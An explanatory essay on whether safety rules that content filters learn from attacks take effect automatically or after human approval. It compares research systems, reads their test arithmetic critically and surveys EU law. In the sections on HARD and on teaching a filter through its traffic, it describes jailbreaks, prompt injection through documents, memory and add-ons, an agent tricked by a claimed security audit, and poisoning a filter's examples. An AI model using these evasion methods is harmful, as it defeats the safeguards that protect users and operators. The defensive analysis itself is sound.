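# Human approval or automatic deployment of the safety rules that content filters learn

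## How a content filter learns a rule, and where a person can approve it

A content filter is software that checks messages, prompts or a language model's outputs and blocks, flags or passes each one. Online platforms use filters against scams and abuse. Chatbot companies use them to check what goes into and comes out of the language model, and engineers often call these filters guardrails. Traditionally, people write the rules, or train the filter once and leave it unchanged until the next release. Some filters now learn rules from attacks that got past them, and their operators have to decide whether a learned rule takes effect at once or only after a person approves it.

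### The four forms of a learned rule

A learned rule is any change in a filter's behaviour that software derives from examples. Suppose the examples are scam messages on an online marketplace, all similar to "Your parcel is on hold, pay the release fee here", with a link. A rule learned from them can take four forms.

The simplest kind of rule is a text pattern. For example, `parcel.*fee` matches every message in which "parcel" comes somewhere before "fee". In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) had a language model write such patterns to catch jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The model refined each pattern to catch the sample attacks while matching as few as possible of a fixed set of harmless prompts. Anyone who knows the notation can tell exactly what a pattern matches, but can't tell from the pattern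 alone how many harmless messages will match it.

A written policy states the rule in ordinary language, such as "Block messages that ask for a fee to release a parcel." A language model reads the policy alongside each incoming message and judges whether it applies. *AIR* (2026), which describes a safety system for AI agents (programs in which a language model plans and carries out actions), gives a rule of this sort that blocks plans to copy files from system directories into user folders. People can read such a rule without training, but its effect depends on how the model interprets the words. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the filter that Uber runs around its customer-facing agents. It reports a test of a written list of permitted requests, to which a list of forbidden ones was then added. The second list raised the share of legitimate messages blocked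 on the paper's benchmark from 3.6% to 8.2%, which nobody could have worked out by reading the two lists.

The software can also store the scam message as an example and compare later messages with it. One method converts each message into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that is close to the embeddings of messages with similar meaning, and blocks any message whose embedding is close enough to a stored one. Another method shows stored messages to the filter's language model as precedents; Peng and colleagues used the five most similar. In *GuardrailAgent* (2026), a prompt that passes the input check but fails a later check on the output becomes a candidate for the store. A person can read a stored message but can't tell from it how wide a range of other messages it will affect.

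Retrained weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are the form of learned rule that nobody can read. A new round of training on parcel scams might move one weight from 0.4127 to 0.4131 and millions of others by similar amounts. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial filter with 1.7 billion weights that learns this way. A reviewer can look at the training examples and the test results, but not at the rule.

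Choosing rules that people can read does not always make a filter less accurate. In the experiments of Peng and colleagues, retraining reduced successful attacks the most and held up best when the attack changed. Text patterns also did well on the original attacks but weakened more against the variants. Pal and colleagues compared stored examples, a retrained classifier and written lists, and chose written lists. Their retrained classifier did worse on agents missing from its training data, and it needed retraining whenever an agent's permitted scope changed.

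### From a missed attack to a live rule

Whatever its form, a learned rule goes through roughly the same steps: trigger, collection of examples, generation, testing, release, monitoring and, if something goes wrong, rollback. The parcel scam example illustrates these steps with invented numbers, alongside what Uber and others do in practice.

The trigger is the event that starts the learning. On the marketplace, it is forty users reporting the parcel message in one morning, after the filter had passed every copy. Elsewhere, it may be a successful test attack by the operator's own staff or a shift in what users ask for. At Uber, a trigger opens an investigation but never changes the active policy by itself.

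The software then collects the reported messages, similar ones from the logs, and harmless messages that look similar, such as a seller telling a buyer what the courier charges. If there are too few real examples, a language model can write more. Peng and colleagues generated 1,000 imitations for each type of attack, in some runs from a single observed case. The software uses one part of the collection to write the rule and holds out the rest to test it. Pal and colleagues never split near-duplicates, or variants from the same attack campaign, between the two parts, because a rule could then pass its test by recognising copies. They also cap how much any one source can contribute, which makes it harder for a single person to flood the sample.

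The software generates a draft rule, `parcel.*fee`, from the first part. Uber's equivalent program works only on a draft and cannot change labels or the live policy, or approve its own proposal.

The software tests the draft rule on the held-out examples, here 200 scam messages and 1,000 harmless ones. The draft blocks 195 of the scams but also 80 harmless messages, which is too many. The software therefore returns to the examples it learned from and adds the condition that a link must follow the word "fee". The new version blocks 180 scams and 10 harmless messages, and passes. Pal and colleagues use a stricter test, in which candidates must clear fixed thresholds on clear-cut cases that no update may get wrong, on deliberately difficult attacks, and on a sample of real traffic.

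An operator can release a rule gradually, starting with shadow mode, in which the rule runs on live traffic and logs what it would have blocked but blocks nothing. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran a newly trained filter from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in shadow mode for a month. It flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% reported for an earlier system. The marketplace's parcel rule does worse, flagging nearly 11,000 of a million messages a day. In a sample from the log, most are from sellers pointing buyers to a courier's price page. The software adds an exception for links to known couriers, the rule goes through testing again, and the daily count falls to about 1,000. The operator then releases the rule in stages, applying it to 1% of traffic, then 10%, then all of it.

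Once the rule is live, the operator watches block counts, complaints and appeals. Pal and colleagues warn that a block rate is not an error rate, because calculating an error rate requires messages whose correct labels someone has established independently. Three weeks later, complaints from sellers rise because a large courier has moved its price page to an address that the exception does not cover.

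The operator rolls back to the version in force before the change. Uber prepares for this by making every change to an active policy in a new copy and keeping the old one ready. On the marketplace, rollback lets the parcel scam through again until a corrected rule takes effect, and the sellers' messages that the rule blocked stay undelivered unless somebody releases them.

### Where a person can stand

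A person can intervene at four points in this pipeline: to confirm the trigger, approve the rule, approve its release, or check the rule after it is live.

Someone who confirms the trigger sees the reported messages and judges whether they are an attack. This guards against mistaken or malicious reports, but there is no rule to review yet. Someone who approves the rule sees the draft and its test results, and might ask why a pattern against scams consists only of "parcel", "fee" and a link. Someone who approves the release can see the shadow log, where the marketplace's fault first appeared. Someone who checks a live rule can use the most evidence, including complaints, but the rule has already been blocking people's messages.

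An approval gate is a point that a rule cannot pass until a person approves it. Uber has one before every activation. Deployment is automatic if a rule takes effect on live traffic without a person's approval, even if people confirm triggers or check afterwards. Product labels don't reliably show whether deployment is automatic. The documentation for Promptfoo's *Adaptive Guardrails*, which is already on sale, says that it "updates automatically" but also tells customers to click an update button and review the new policies.

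### Approving a rule and reviewing a decision

A moderator who upholds or lifts a block after an appeal reviews a single decision, which concerns one message and its sender. A person who approves the parcel rule decides in advance how the filter will treat every later message, which on the marketplace means a million a day. A rule reaches more messages when several products share a list. All of Uber's agents refer to one central list of attack patterns, so that, as Pal and colleagues put it, "a signature added once is enforced everywhere".

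Much public argument about "human review" concerns only whether users can get a person to look at a post that a machine has blocked. A platform can offer such appeals to everyone and still let software write its rules without anyone's approval, or it can have staff approve each rule and hear no appeals. A well-run pipeline connects the two. Uber's analysts judge individual disputed interactions, and the mistakes they confirm can start the next revision of the policy. Without such a link, a moderator may release the same seller's message every day while the rule keeps blocking it.

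### Counting a filter's errors

A false positive is harmless content that the filter wrongly blocks, and a false negative is harmful content that it wrongly passes. True positives and true negatives are the correct blocks and the correct passes. Writing TP, FP, FN and TN for the four counts, the usual measures are:

- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of blocks that were right
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of harmful items that the filter caught
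- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), a single score that is high only when precision and recall are both high
- false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless items that the filter blocked

The formula for F1 leaves out true negatives, so the score depends heavily on how much harmless material the test contains. The table shows this effect for the version of the parcel rule that passed testing, before the exception for couriers, and assumes that one live message in a thousand is a scam.

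| | Test set | One day of live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Scam messages | 200 | 1,000 |
| Harmless messages | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Scams blocked (TP) | 180 | 900 |
| Scams passed (FN) | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless messages blocked (FP) | 10 | 9,990 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| Precision | 94.7% | 8.3% |
| F1 | 92.3% | 15.1% |

The rule has not changed between the columns, and neither has its rate of error on either kind of message. Only the mix has. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general relation, in which p is the share of harmful items in the traffic:

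precision = (p × recall) / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false-positive rate)

If 0.1% of messages are harmful and the filter has 90% recall, precision reaches 90% only if the false-positive rate falls to about 0.01%, or one harmless message in 10,000. A held-out set of 1,000 harmless messages is too small to measure a rate that low.

Measurements on real traffic look much the same. In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) ran several filters on 3,000 randomly chosen prompts from Polish users of language models. Llama Guard 3 8B, a widely used filter from Meta, wrongly flagged 9.3% of the prompts, and only 13.62% of its flags were right. The smaller of the team's own two filters wrongly flagged 0.63%, and 77.65% of its flags were right. The comparison between filters is rough because annotators applied each filter's own definition of harm. They also labelled only prompts that at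 least one filter had flagged, so the filters' recall is unknown. An operator can lower a filter's false-positive rate by letting it catch less. When Wróbel and colleagues corrected the threshold at which their smaller filter flags crime, wrong flags on the real prompts fell from 1.20% to 0.63%, but recall on a separate set of toxic prompts, nearly all about crime, fell from 70.2% to 55.7%.

A good F1 score on a test set rich in harmful items is therefore weak evidence about live traffic. *Baszta* (2026), on another Polish filter, notes that a detector that flags broadly can score well on such a set, yet its precision can fall below 10% on real prompts. The same caution applies to software that grades its own rules. Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues (2026) report in *Lattice* an F1 of 91% for policies that software wrote and revised, but half the conversations in the test set were harmful.

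### Three positions

Operators and researchers disagree about which checks a learned rule should have to pass. Under automatic deployment, a rule that passes the software's own tests takes effect on live traffic without anyone's approval. Under approval of every rule, no learned rule blocks anything until a person approves it. Under approval at selected points, people make certain decisions, such as whether to confirm a trigger or release a rule that exceeds a set limit, and software handles the rest.

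## The case for deploying learned rules automatically

Supporters of automatic deployment argue that attacks change faster than people can write rules against them. The paper on *GuardrailAgent* reports that new jailbreak variants appear almost daily. Staff at Sangfor, the Chinese security company whose filter Ming and colleagues describe, used to find and sort each new attack, label fresh examples, retrain the filter and release it. They could take on only three or four new kinds of threat a month. Hiring more staff would help only for a while if attackers keep producing variants. Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, add that nobody can list in advance all the ways an AI agent might fail, so its defences need continual repair.

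Supporters also argue that software can do an approver's checking. It can run a candidate rule on hundreds of labelled conversations, reject the rule if the score falls, and restore the old version. A person who only reads the rule has less evidence to judge it by, as Uber's two lists showed. *Trace2Policy* (2026), a paper on software that learns rules for handling freight waybills, offers some evidence that measurement works better than judgement. A redesign based on intuition and adopted without testing scored 9 to 11 points lower, while 22 days of small, measured edits improved the results on every benchmark. This supports testing rules, but it isn't evidence against having a person approve a rule that has passed its tests.

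The case for automatic deployment depends on how good the tests are. If they are good enough, waiting for an approver delays deployment with no benefit. Three research systems, Lattice, GuardrailAgent and HARD, learn rules without anyone's approval. Their reported results come from benchmarks, not live traffic.

### A loop that writes and tests its own policies

Lattice, a system that Broadhurst and colleagues built at Distyl AI, learns written policies. One small language model, GPT-4o mini, carries out every step. The first stage starts from 100 conversations already labeled harmful or harmless. Lattice plays out each one as a short exchange with an invented user and records whether any policy fires. When the policies miss something harmful, it broadens a related policy or writes a new one. When a policy fires on something harmless, it narrows that policy. It also deletes policies that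 never fire and merges similar ones. After each round, it keeps the new set only if its F1 score is at least as high as the best so far. Otherwise it goes back to the best set.

This stage began with 23 policies and an F1 of 82%, and by the seventh round it had 6 policies and an F1 of 93%. On 652 held-out conversations the score was 91%, compared with 87% for NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit from Nvidia, and 66% for Llama Guard. The whole construction cost about $20 and took 46 minutes.

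Broadhurst and colleagues print two of the learned policies. One is for detecting illegal, unsafe or unethical behaviour, and it names underage vaping, weapons at school and unauthorised activities in prisons, which look like leftovers from particular training conversations. The caption describes exclusions for educational and hypothetical discussions, but the printed policy has none. A careful reader would notice this omission, but an F1 test would reveal it only if the test set contained enough such discussions.

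The second stage adapts the policies after deployment, without human supervision, in four steps:

1. Risk assessment. The software checks each new conversation against the learned policies and against a general-purpose safety filter. If the general filter fires and no learned policy does, the conversation counts as a gap.
2. Case expansion. For each gap, a language model infers what the attacker wanted and searches for other ways to get it. The software sorts the resulting conversations into successful attacks, blocked attacks and false alarms.
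3. Rule editing. The software broadens policies or writes new ones to stop the successful attacks, narrows those that caused false alarms, and merges duplicates.
4. Acceptance. The new set replaces the old one only if F1 does not fall. If it falls, the software reverts to the old set.

Broadhurst and colleagues tried this on 100 conversations about ethics, a subject the first stage had not covered. The software found 8 gaps, generated 24 test cases and made 5 updates, and F1 rose from 86% to 93%. If half the conversations were harmful, as in the team's other sets, the rise amounts to only about seven fewer mistakes. The team gives a margin of error for the held-out result but not for this one.

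### Learning from public sources and from near misses

Lattice looks for gaps in its own traffic, while GuardrailAgent also collects attacks that other people have published. GuardrailAgent has three knowledge bases. The first held about 2,400 jailbreak prompts in the main experiments, the second held summaries of 30 research papers on attack methods, and the third held about 900 replies that models gave after a successful jailbreak. The input check compares each prompt with the closest matches in the first knowledge base, then with the attack methods in the second. If the prompt gets through, the output check compares the model's reply with those in the third.

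The software fills these stores on a schedule that the operator sets, such as weekly or monthly. It searches a public repository for datasets whose titles mention jailbreaks, ranks them by likes and downloads, and copies their prompts and replies. It also searches for new papers by keyword and summarises them. Attacks that only the output check caught also become candidates for the first store.

To test the feedback alone, the developers started with an untrained system and gave it no outside material. The input check's detection rate rose from 0.033 to 0.800 after about 90 adversarial prompts. Most of that gain came from attacks built on a fixed template, where a few stored examples let the system recognise nearly all the rest. Detection stayed much weaker for TAP and PAIR, two methods in which a language model keeps rewriting the prompt. With all three stores filled, the system detected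 93.9% of attacks on one model, compared with 72.0% for the best of the other filters. However, the first store already contained prompts made by two of the tested attack methods, so some of these attacks were not new to the system.

The choice of models also favoured the feedback loop. The developers chose three older models with weak built-in protection (ChatGLM3-6B, Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo) to make the filter's effect easier to see. The loop learns from harmful replies that the output check catches, and a current model that refuses most of these prompts would produce far fewer of them.

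The evidence on wrong blocks is even weaker. GPT-5 wrote the 1,000 harmless test prompts when asked for "legal and unharmful prompts", and the printed examples are easy to recognize as harmless, such as an email asking a professor for more time. GuardrailAgent still blocked 1.6% of them. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, a million prompts would produce about 16,000 wrong blocks at that rate and fewer than 1,000 correct ones.

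Two of the wrong blocks show how a bad example can enter the store. One blocked a request for a debugging exercise for interns, and the other a request for a one-day itinerary in Rome. The first request resembled a stored "jailbreak" for making the model act as a coding mentor, and the second resembled a template for planning an adventure trip. Both stored prompts came from a well-known public collection of jailbreaks, and the printed extracts contain nothing harmful. The developers attribute the errors to cautious matching against old jailbreaks. A simpler explanation is that the collection contained harmless prompts and the software copied them without checking. Anyone who read the travel template before it was stored would probably have rejected it.

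### Rules for an agent's actions

Ruan and colleagues' system, HARD, filters what an agent does as well as what it reads. It learns a written policy, which the agent sees along with its task, and a set of command patterns. The software checks each command against these patterns before the agent runs it.

The software runs a batch of known attacks against the agent and collects those that succeed. A language model reads the record of each failure and decides which kind of rule should fix it. If one command did the damage and a pattern could match it without catching much else, the failure goes to a program that writes command patterns. If the problem lay in the agent's judgement, such as trusting instructions in a document, the failure goes to a program that writes policy. Uncertain cases also go to the policy writer. Before writing a pattern, the pattern writer has to identify the harmful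 command and the exact part that made it dangerous, and it may conclude that no such command exists.

In one example, an attacker asked the agent to list the programs on a computer that run with their owner's privileges, and called the request a security audit. Such a list is useful for taking over the machine. After one failure, the software wrote the pattern `find.*-perm -?4000`, which blocked the next attempt. From the same failure, the policy writer wrote a policy that exempted authorised audits, and the attacker got through by claiming to be doing one. The pattern is safer here, but it would also block a real administrator's audit.

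Ruan and colleagues compared HARD with three handcrafted defences on attacks it had not learned from. Their text and results table give different figures for HARD, so both appear here. All figures are percentages of attacks that succeeded.

| Where the attack is hidden | No defence | Best handcrafted defence | HARD (results table) | HARD (text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own request | 66.3 | 36.1 | 12.1 | 15.4 |
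| A document or web page that the agent reads | 20.5 | 19.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| The agent's stored memory | 63.9 | 36.5 | 13.9 | 6.7 |
| An add-on that the agent uses | 60.5 | 39.5 | 7.4 | 10.2 |

HARD does much better than the handcrafted defences on either set of figures. It also seems to interfere little with ordinary work. According to the results table, agents with HARD completed 91% to 97% of harmless tasks, compared with 84% to 97% for the handcrafted defences. There were only 25 such tasks, though, which Ruan and colleagues acknowledge is too few to tell the defences apart.

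The instructions to the pattern writer forbid any rule based on the folders in which the benchmark runs its tasks, to prevent rules that match accidental features of the examples. If every recorded attack ran in a folder called `/test/workspace`, a pattern that matched the folder name would catch all of them, but it would also block every harmless task in that folder and miss the same attack anywhere else. On the marketplace, a similar rule might block every message naming one courier because the first wave of scams happened to use that name. If the harmless test messages never mentioned the courier, the rule would pass with a perfect score. HARD relies on an instruction to a language model to prevent this, and the published procedure has no separate check that the model followed it.

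Two further results show how learned rules can go wrong. When GPT-5.5 wrote the rules against poisoned memory, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 63.9% to 20.3%, and agents completed 94.9% of harmless tasks. But when an attack was present, the share of the user's own task that agents completed fell from 57.8% to 7.2%. Testing only on harmless tasks would not have revealed this drop. In another experiment, HARD accumulated 97 command patterns against attacks spread over several turns. These patterns reduced the share of successful attacks from 36.6% to 23.2% on the examples HARD had learned from, but only from 28.9% to 26.5% on new ones.

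HARD applies each update immediately, before the next batch of failures, and has no step for rejecting or reversing it. The GuardrailAgent paper describes no acceptance test for new entries. The argument for automatic deployment depends on testing each change and undoing the bad ones, and of the three systems, only Lattice does both.

### What an F1 test lets through

Lattice's condition that F1 must not fall still allows large increases in wrong blocks. The example here uses an invented test set of 500 harmful and 500 harmless items, and an update that makes the filter stricter. The lower half of the table shows the same error rates applied to a million live messages, of which one in a thousand is harmful.

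| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| **Test set** | | |
| Harmful items caught | 430 | 480 |
| Harmless items wrongly blocked | 40 | 90 |
| Recall | 86% | 96% |
| False-positive rate | 8% | 18% |
| F1 | 0.887 | 0.897 |
| **One million live messages** | | |
| Harmful messages caught | 860 | 960 |
| Harmless messages wrongly blocked | 79,920 | 179,820 |
| Precision | 1.1% | 0.5% |
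| F1 | 0.021 | 0.011 |

The update passes the test, although false positives more than double. On live traffic, it catches 100 more harmful messages but blocks 99,900 more harmless ones. F1 there falls by half, so the same acceptance rule would have rejected the update if the test set had matched live traffic.

The formula for F1 explains why. If H is the number of harmful items in the test set, then F1 = 2TP / (TP + FP + H), and an update passes as long as

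(new FP + H) / (old FP + H) ≤ new TP / old TP

In the example, the filter catches 11.6% more harmful items, so the sum of H and the wrong blocks can also grow by 11.6%, from 540 to 602. Since H stays at 500, wrong blocks can rise from 40 to 102. A test set with a smaller share of harmful items leaves less room for additional wrong blocks. At these error rates, the update passes only if more than about 44% of the test items are harmful.

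Lattice's results raise the same concern. Its precision and recall on the balanced held-out set imply that it wrongly flagged about 10% of the harmless conversations. At that rate, if one conversation in a thousand were harmful, Lattice would make more than a hundred wrong blocks for every correct one. Broadhurst and colleagues defend this trade-off by arguing that, in safety-critical uses, missing something harmful is worse than an occasional wrong block. That may be right for a small service where a single failure could be disastrous, but wrong blocks would be frequent at this rate.

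The difficulty of the harmless items in a test set matters as well as their number. One detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless cases but 38.7% of difficult ones. A test made up of easy cases, such as GuardrailAgent's, can therefore make a filter look much better than it is.

### Where the labels come from

Calculating F1 requires a correct label for every test item, but conversations from live use arrive without labels. Lattice's published algorithm takes "unlabeled deployment data" as its input, yet it calculates F1 on that data before and after each update. The accompanying text also mentions a held-out set, the gaps and the generated attacks as test material. Missing labels were not a problem in the experiment, because every conversation came from ProsocialDialog, a labeled public collection.

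On live traffic without such labels, the loop would have to rely on its own components, with the general-purpose filter determining which conversations counted as missed threats and GPT-4o mini determining which generated attacks had succeeded. If the general filter wrongly flagged a harmless conversation, the software would look for a harmful purpose in it, generate variations and write a policy to block them. The test could then count the new blocks as successes. The old policies also score zero on the gap conversations, since a gap is a conversation that none of them flagged, so any change that catches one more looks like an improvement on that part of the test.

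The opposite error, a missed attack, would go unnoticed. Ming and colleagues point out that if both the general filter and the learned policies miss an attack, it never appears as a gap, so Lattice cannot learn from it. The same model also writes the policies, generates the attacks and runs the tests, and may make the same mistake at each step.

### How supporters can improve the tests

Supporters can answer much of this without asking a person to approve each rule. One option is for Lattice to replace F1 with a weighted sum of precision and recall. If precision counts double, the update in the example scores 2.64, down from 2.69, and fails. But weighting alone doesn't prevent a large rise in wrong blocks. An update that caught 480 harmful items and wrongly blocked 70 harmless ones would pass, even though it raised the false-positive rate from 8% to 14%. An operator can also calculate precision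 for the share of harmful messages expected in live traffic. Because operators rarely know the true share, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends doing this for a range of plausible shares and stating which was assumed.

A separate cap on false positives is more direct. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), which studies what happens to a filter when the model beneath it changes, counts the change as damage if the false-positive rate at least doubles. The update in the example would fail that test because it multiplies the rate by 2.25. Capping each increase is not enough, because three updates that each raised the rate by 80% would together multiply it nearly sixfold. The operator also needs a fixed ceiling and a test set large enough to enforce it. A filter that blocked none of 500 harmless test items could still have a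 true false-positive rate of 0.6%, or about 6,000 wrong blocks per million harmless messages.

Some related systems have stricter conditions. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes a check that reruns every earlier test case and fails if any of them gets worse by a set amount on any measure, even if other results improve. *ESCROW* (2026), on agents that follow company policies, sets a minimum score for each category of case, so that a gain in one can't hide a loss in another. Both papers acknowledge that these guarantees cover only the cases tested. Stricter checks can also reject useful changes. When the developers of the waybill system in *Trace2Policy* removed such a check, accuracy in choosing actions stayed the same and accuracy in choosing categories rose by about 5 points, so they left it out.

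The remaining option is to make the test data independent of the software that writes the rules. Pal and colleagues generated test messages with a different family of language model from the one that runs Uber's filter, so the filter was never tested on its own model's text. But the labels in their published benchmark follow the same list of permitted requests that the filter enforces. If the list wrongly left out a legitimate request, the benchmark would count blocking it as correct. To find that kind of error, someone has to label the messages without working from the list. Automatic deployment with a trustworthy test therefore still needs people, but they would label examples instead of approving rules.

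Broadhurst and colleagues note that automatic changes may be hard to explain in regulated fields that require a record of decisions, and they do not claim that their loop should run unattended everywhere. Their proposals for future work include versions of Lattice with a person in the loop for high-stakes decisions.

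## The case for human approval of every learned rule

Uber's filter is an example of the strictest position, in which software may draft and test a rule but only a person can activate it. Supporters argue that no test can determine what a filter should block, that a person reading a rule can see when it is too broad, that attackers can corrupt the examples a filter learns from, and that someone must be accountable for the result. These arguments do not depend on people measuring errors better than software does. Some of them support a human check elsewhere in the pipeline better than they support approval of the rule itself.

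### Deciding what people may say

Hardly anyone thinks a marketplace should carry parcel scams, so a rule against them raises few questions of principle. Other learned rules restrict what people may say about contested subjects. In spring 2026, Sangfor's filter learned to block a category that Ming and colleagues call territorial-sovereignty misinformation, and its F1 score on that category rose from 21.56% to 98.98%. The score measures agreement with the labels in a test set that Sangfor built from its own traffic, not whether those labels are right. Two governments that claim the same island would label many statements about it in opposite ways, and a filter could score 98.98% on either set of labels.

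Eight publicly available filters scored between 0% and 27% on the same test, which Ming and colleagues take as confirmation that the blind spots are real. But some of the filters may have scored low because their developers never meant to block statements about borders. An F1 score does not distinguish a missed attack from a disagreement about what is harmful.

At Sangfor, people only partly decide the labels used in the tests, which weakens the argument for automatic deployment that the tests already contain human judgement. Staff confirm that a new category is harmful and supply a description with at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, roughly half of them harmless, and another program turns the description into instructions for checking the labels. For gambling, those instructions separate lessons in gambling from academic discussion and from warnings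 against it. Staff choose the category, but software settles most of the borderline cases, such as whether an explanation of poker odds for a statistics class counts as a lesson in gambling. A person who reads a sample of those cases can disagree with the software's answers.

Deciding how much each kind of error matters is also a value judgement. When a retrained filter falls somewhat short of its targets, Sangfor's software runs a corrective round of training that penalises missing harmful content more heavily than wrongly blocking acceptable content. That preference is easier to defend for instructions on making weapons than for opinions about a border.

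The argument applies mainly to rules that forbid a new kind of content. Three of the six threats that Ming and colleagues describe were new disguises for familiar content, such as harmful requests rewritten in classical Chinese. A rule that detects the disguise doesn't change what people may ask for. Approval also ensures that a person judges each rule, but not that the judgement is fair. Sangfor's staff created most of the original training data to customers' requirements, and an approver working to the same requirements might pass a one-sided rule about a border.

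### Noticing that a rule is too broad

Almost every useful rule is broader than the attack that prompted it. A pattern that matched only the exact parcel message would miss the next version, so the approver has to judge whether the extra matches will be variants of the scam or ordinary messages. People can use knowledge that isn't in the test set. Someone who knows the notation might notice that `parcel.*fee` also matches "Your parcel has arrived, please leave feedback", because "feedback" begins with "fee". If no test message asks for feedback, the software won't find this fault until the rule runs on live traffic. A human reviewer could also have caught the missing exclusions in Lattice's printed policy and the harmless travel template in GuardrailAgent's store.

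But software can also learn to avoid rules that are too broad. When Sangfor's filter learns a new category, all the harmless training examples concern the same subject as the harmful ones, so the filter can't succeed by blocking the whole subject. In the gambling test, this training cut the share of harmless items wrongly blocked from 17.79% to 1.50%, while the share of harmful items caught rose from 42.58% to 98.88%. For requests framed as role play, the share of harmless items blocked fell from 66.87% to 1.71%. In that case, keeping the old filter until a person had reviewed the new one would have left the broader filter in force.

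Approvers can't judge retrained weights by reading them, and even when a rule is readable, they may notice a possible problem without knowing how large it is. They are therefore most useful for suggesting new tests. On the marketplace, the person who thinks of "feedback" can have the software run the pattern on last month's messages and count the requests for feedback it would have blocked.

### Teaching a filter through its traffic

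People who send messages through a filter that learns from traffic can influence the rules it learns. A seller on the marketplace who wants to silence a competitor could open forty accounts, send messages that copy the competitor's standard wording but add a scam link, and have other accounts report those messages. Software that learns from the reports may then write a rule that blocks the competitor's real messages. A scammer could instead send many harmless messages that resemble the scam, so that the software narrows its rule until the scam gets through.

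The same problem arose earlier in network security. Research published between 2004 and 2008 found that planted traffic could mislead programs that generate signatures automatically. Signatures are the patterns defences use to recognise network attacks.

Sangfor's pipeline looks for conversations unlike anything in the filter's training data, groups similar ones, and alerts staff when a group reaches 30. An attacker could therefore trigger an alert with only 30 unusual but similar messages. Staff then decide whether the group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what customers discuss, or noise. Ming and colleagues keep this step manual partly because it makes the loop "hard to poison", although they report no experiment in which anyone tries to poison it.

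Sangfor's check takes place before the software writes any rule. Planted examples are easier to detect at that stage because the reviewer can see who sent the messages, when they arrived and whether the reports look coordinated. A reviewer who sees only the finished rule may still notice the manipulation if it leaves a visible trace, such as the competitor's shop name in a pattern. A retrained classifier would show no such trace, and its test results could look excellent if the test set also included the planted messages.

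Automatic defences can prevent some manipulation. Uber's cap on how much any one source contributes would limit a single account, but to limit a seller with forty accounts, the operator would have to recognise that they all belong to that seller. The risk of manipulation is therefore a good reason to have someone check the evidence behind a rule, but a weaker reason to have someone approve the rule itself.

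### Answering for a rule

A seller whose messages are blocked may want to know who decided to block them and why. If a person approved the rule, the company can name someone who had the power to refuse it and show what that person saw. If the rule was deployed automatically, the company can show a test score and a log. The company is responsible for its filter in either case, but human approval makes it harder for anyone there to blame the software for a bad rule.

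This benefit depends on whether the approver has real power to refuse. Someone with two minutes for each rule, no access to the test data and a manager who expects fast approval has little such power, and recording that person's name would mostly identify somebody to blame. Answerability also doesn't require approving rules one at a time. A senior employee could be answerable for the whole automatic process, including its tests and mistakes, much as a factory manager answers for products that no one inspected individually.

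### What European law requires

European Union law regulates both AI systems and online moderation, but none of the five provisions in the table requires a person to approve a learned rule.

| Provision | Whom or what it covers | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems | People can monitor the system, override its outputs and stop it | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
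| AI Act, Article 15(4) | High-risk AI systems that keep learning after release | Developers reduce the risk of harmful feedback loops | The same dates |
| Digital Services Act, Article 15 | Online intermediaries, except most small firms | Public reports on moderation, including automated moderation | 17 February 2024 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Hosting services, including online platforms | Reasons for each restriction, given to the affected user | 17 February 2024 |
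| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Online platforms, except most small firms | A complaints system in which software does not decide alone | 17 February 2024 |

The European Commission's *Article 14* covers the supervision of a system while it is in use. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its outputs, interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. The closest provision to an approval requirement is Article 14(5), which covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but they don't have to approve the rule that produced it. Police and border authorities may be exempt from this requirement.

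Article 15(4) is more relevant to learned rules. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers of high-risk systems that keep learning must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A filter that treats its own past blocks as examples of harmful content would create this risk. Human approval of new rules could be one way to control it, but the Article doesn't prescribe specific measures. Article 15(5) also requires protection, where appropriate, against planted training data. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15, so operators can't yet be sure how much it requires of them.

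Most content filters probably fall outside both Articles. One route to high-risk status is Annex III of the AI Act, which lists specific uses in eight areas, such as hiring, credit and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) call this list exhaustive, and it does not include content moderation. Even for elections, the area closest to online speech, the examples in the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* are tools such as targeted political advertising and campaign chatbots.

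A filter could still be covered as part of a larger system. The draft guidelines treat connected AI systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. A filter that discards applicants' answers to a hiring chatbot might be part of such a system. Adding an approval step would not exempt the system, because the guidelines classify systems by their intended purpose, regardless of how much humans are involved.

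Neither Article applies yet. A recent amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the obligations for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists 2 August 2028 as the date the obligations start for high-risk AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate.

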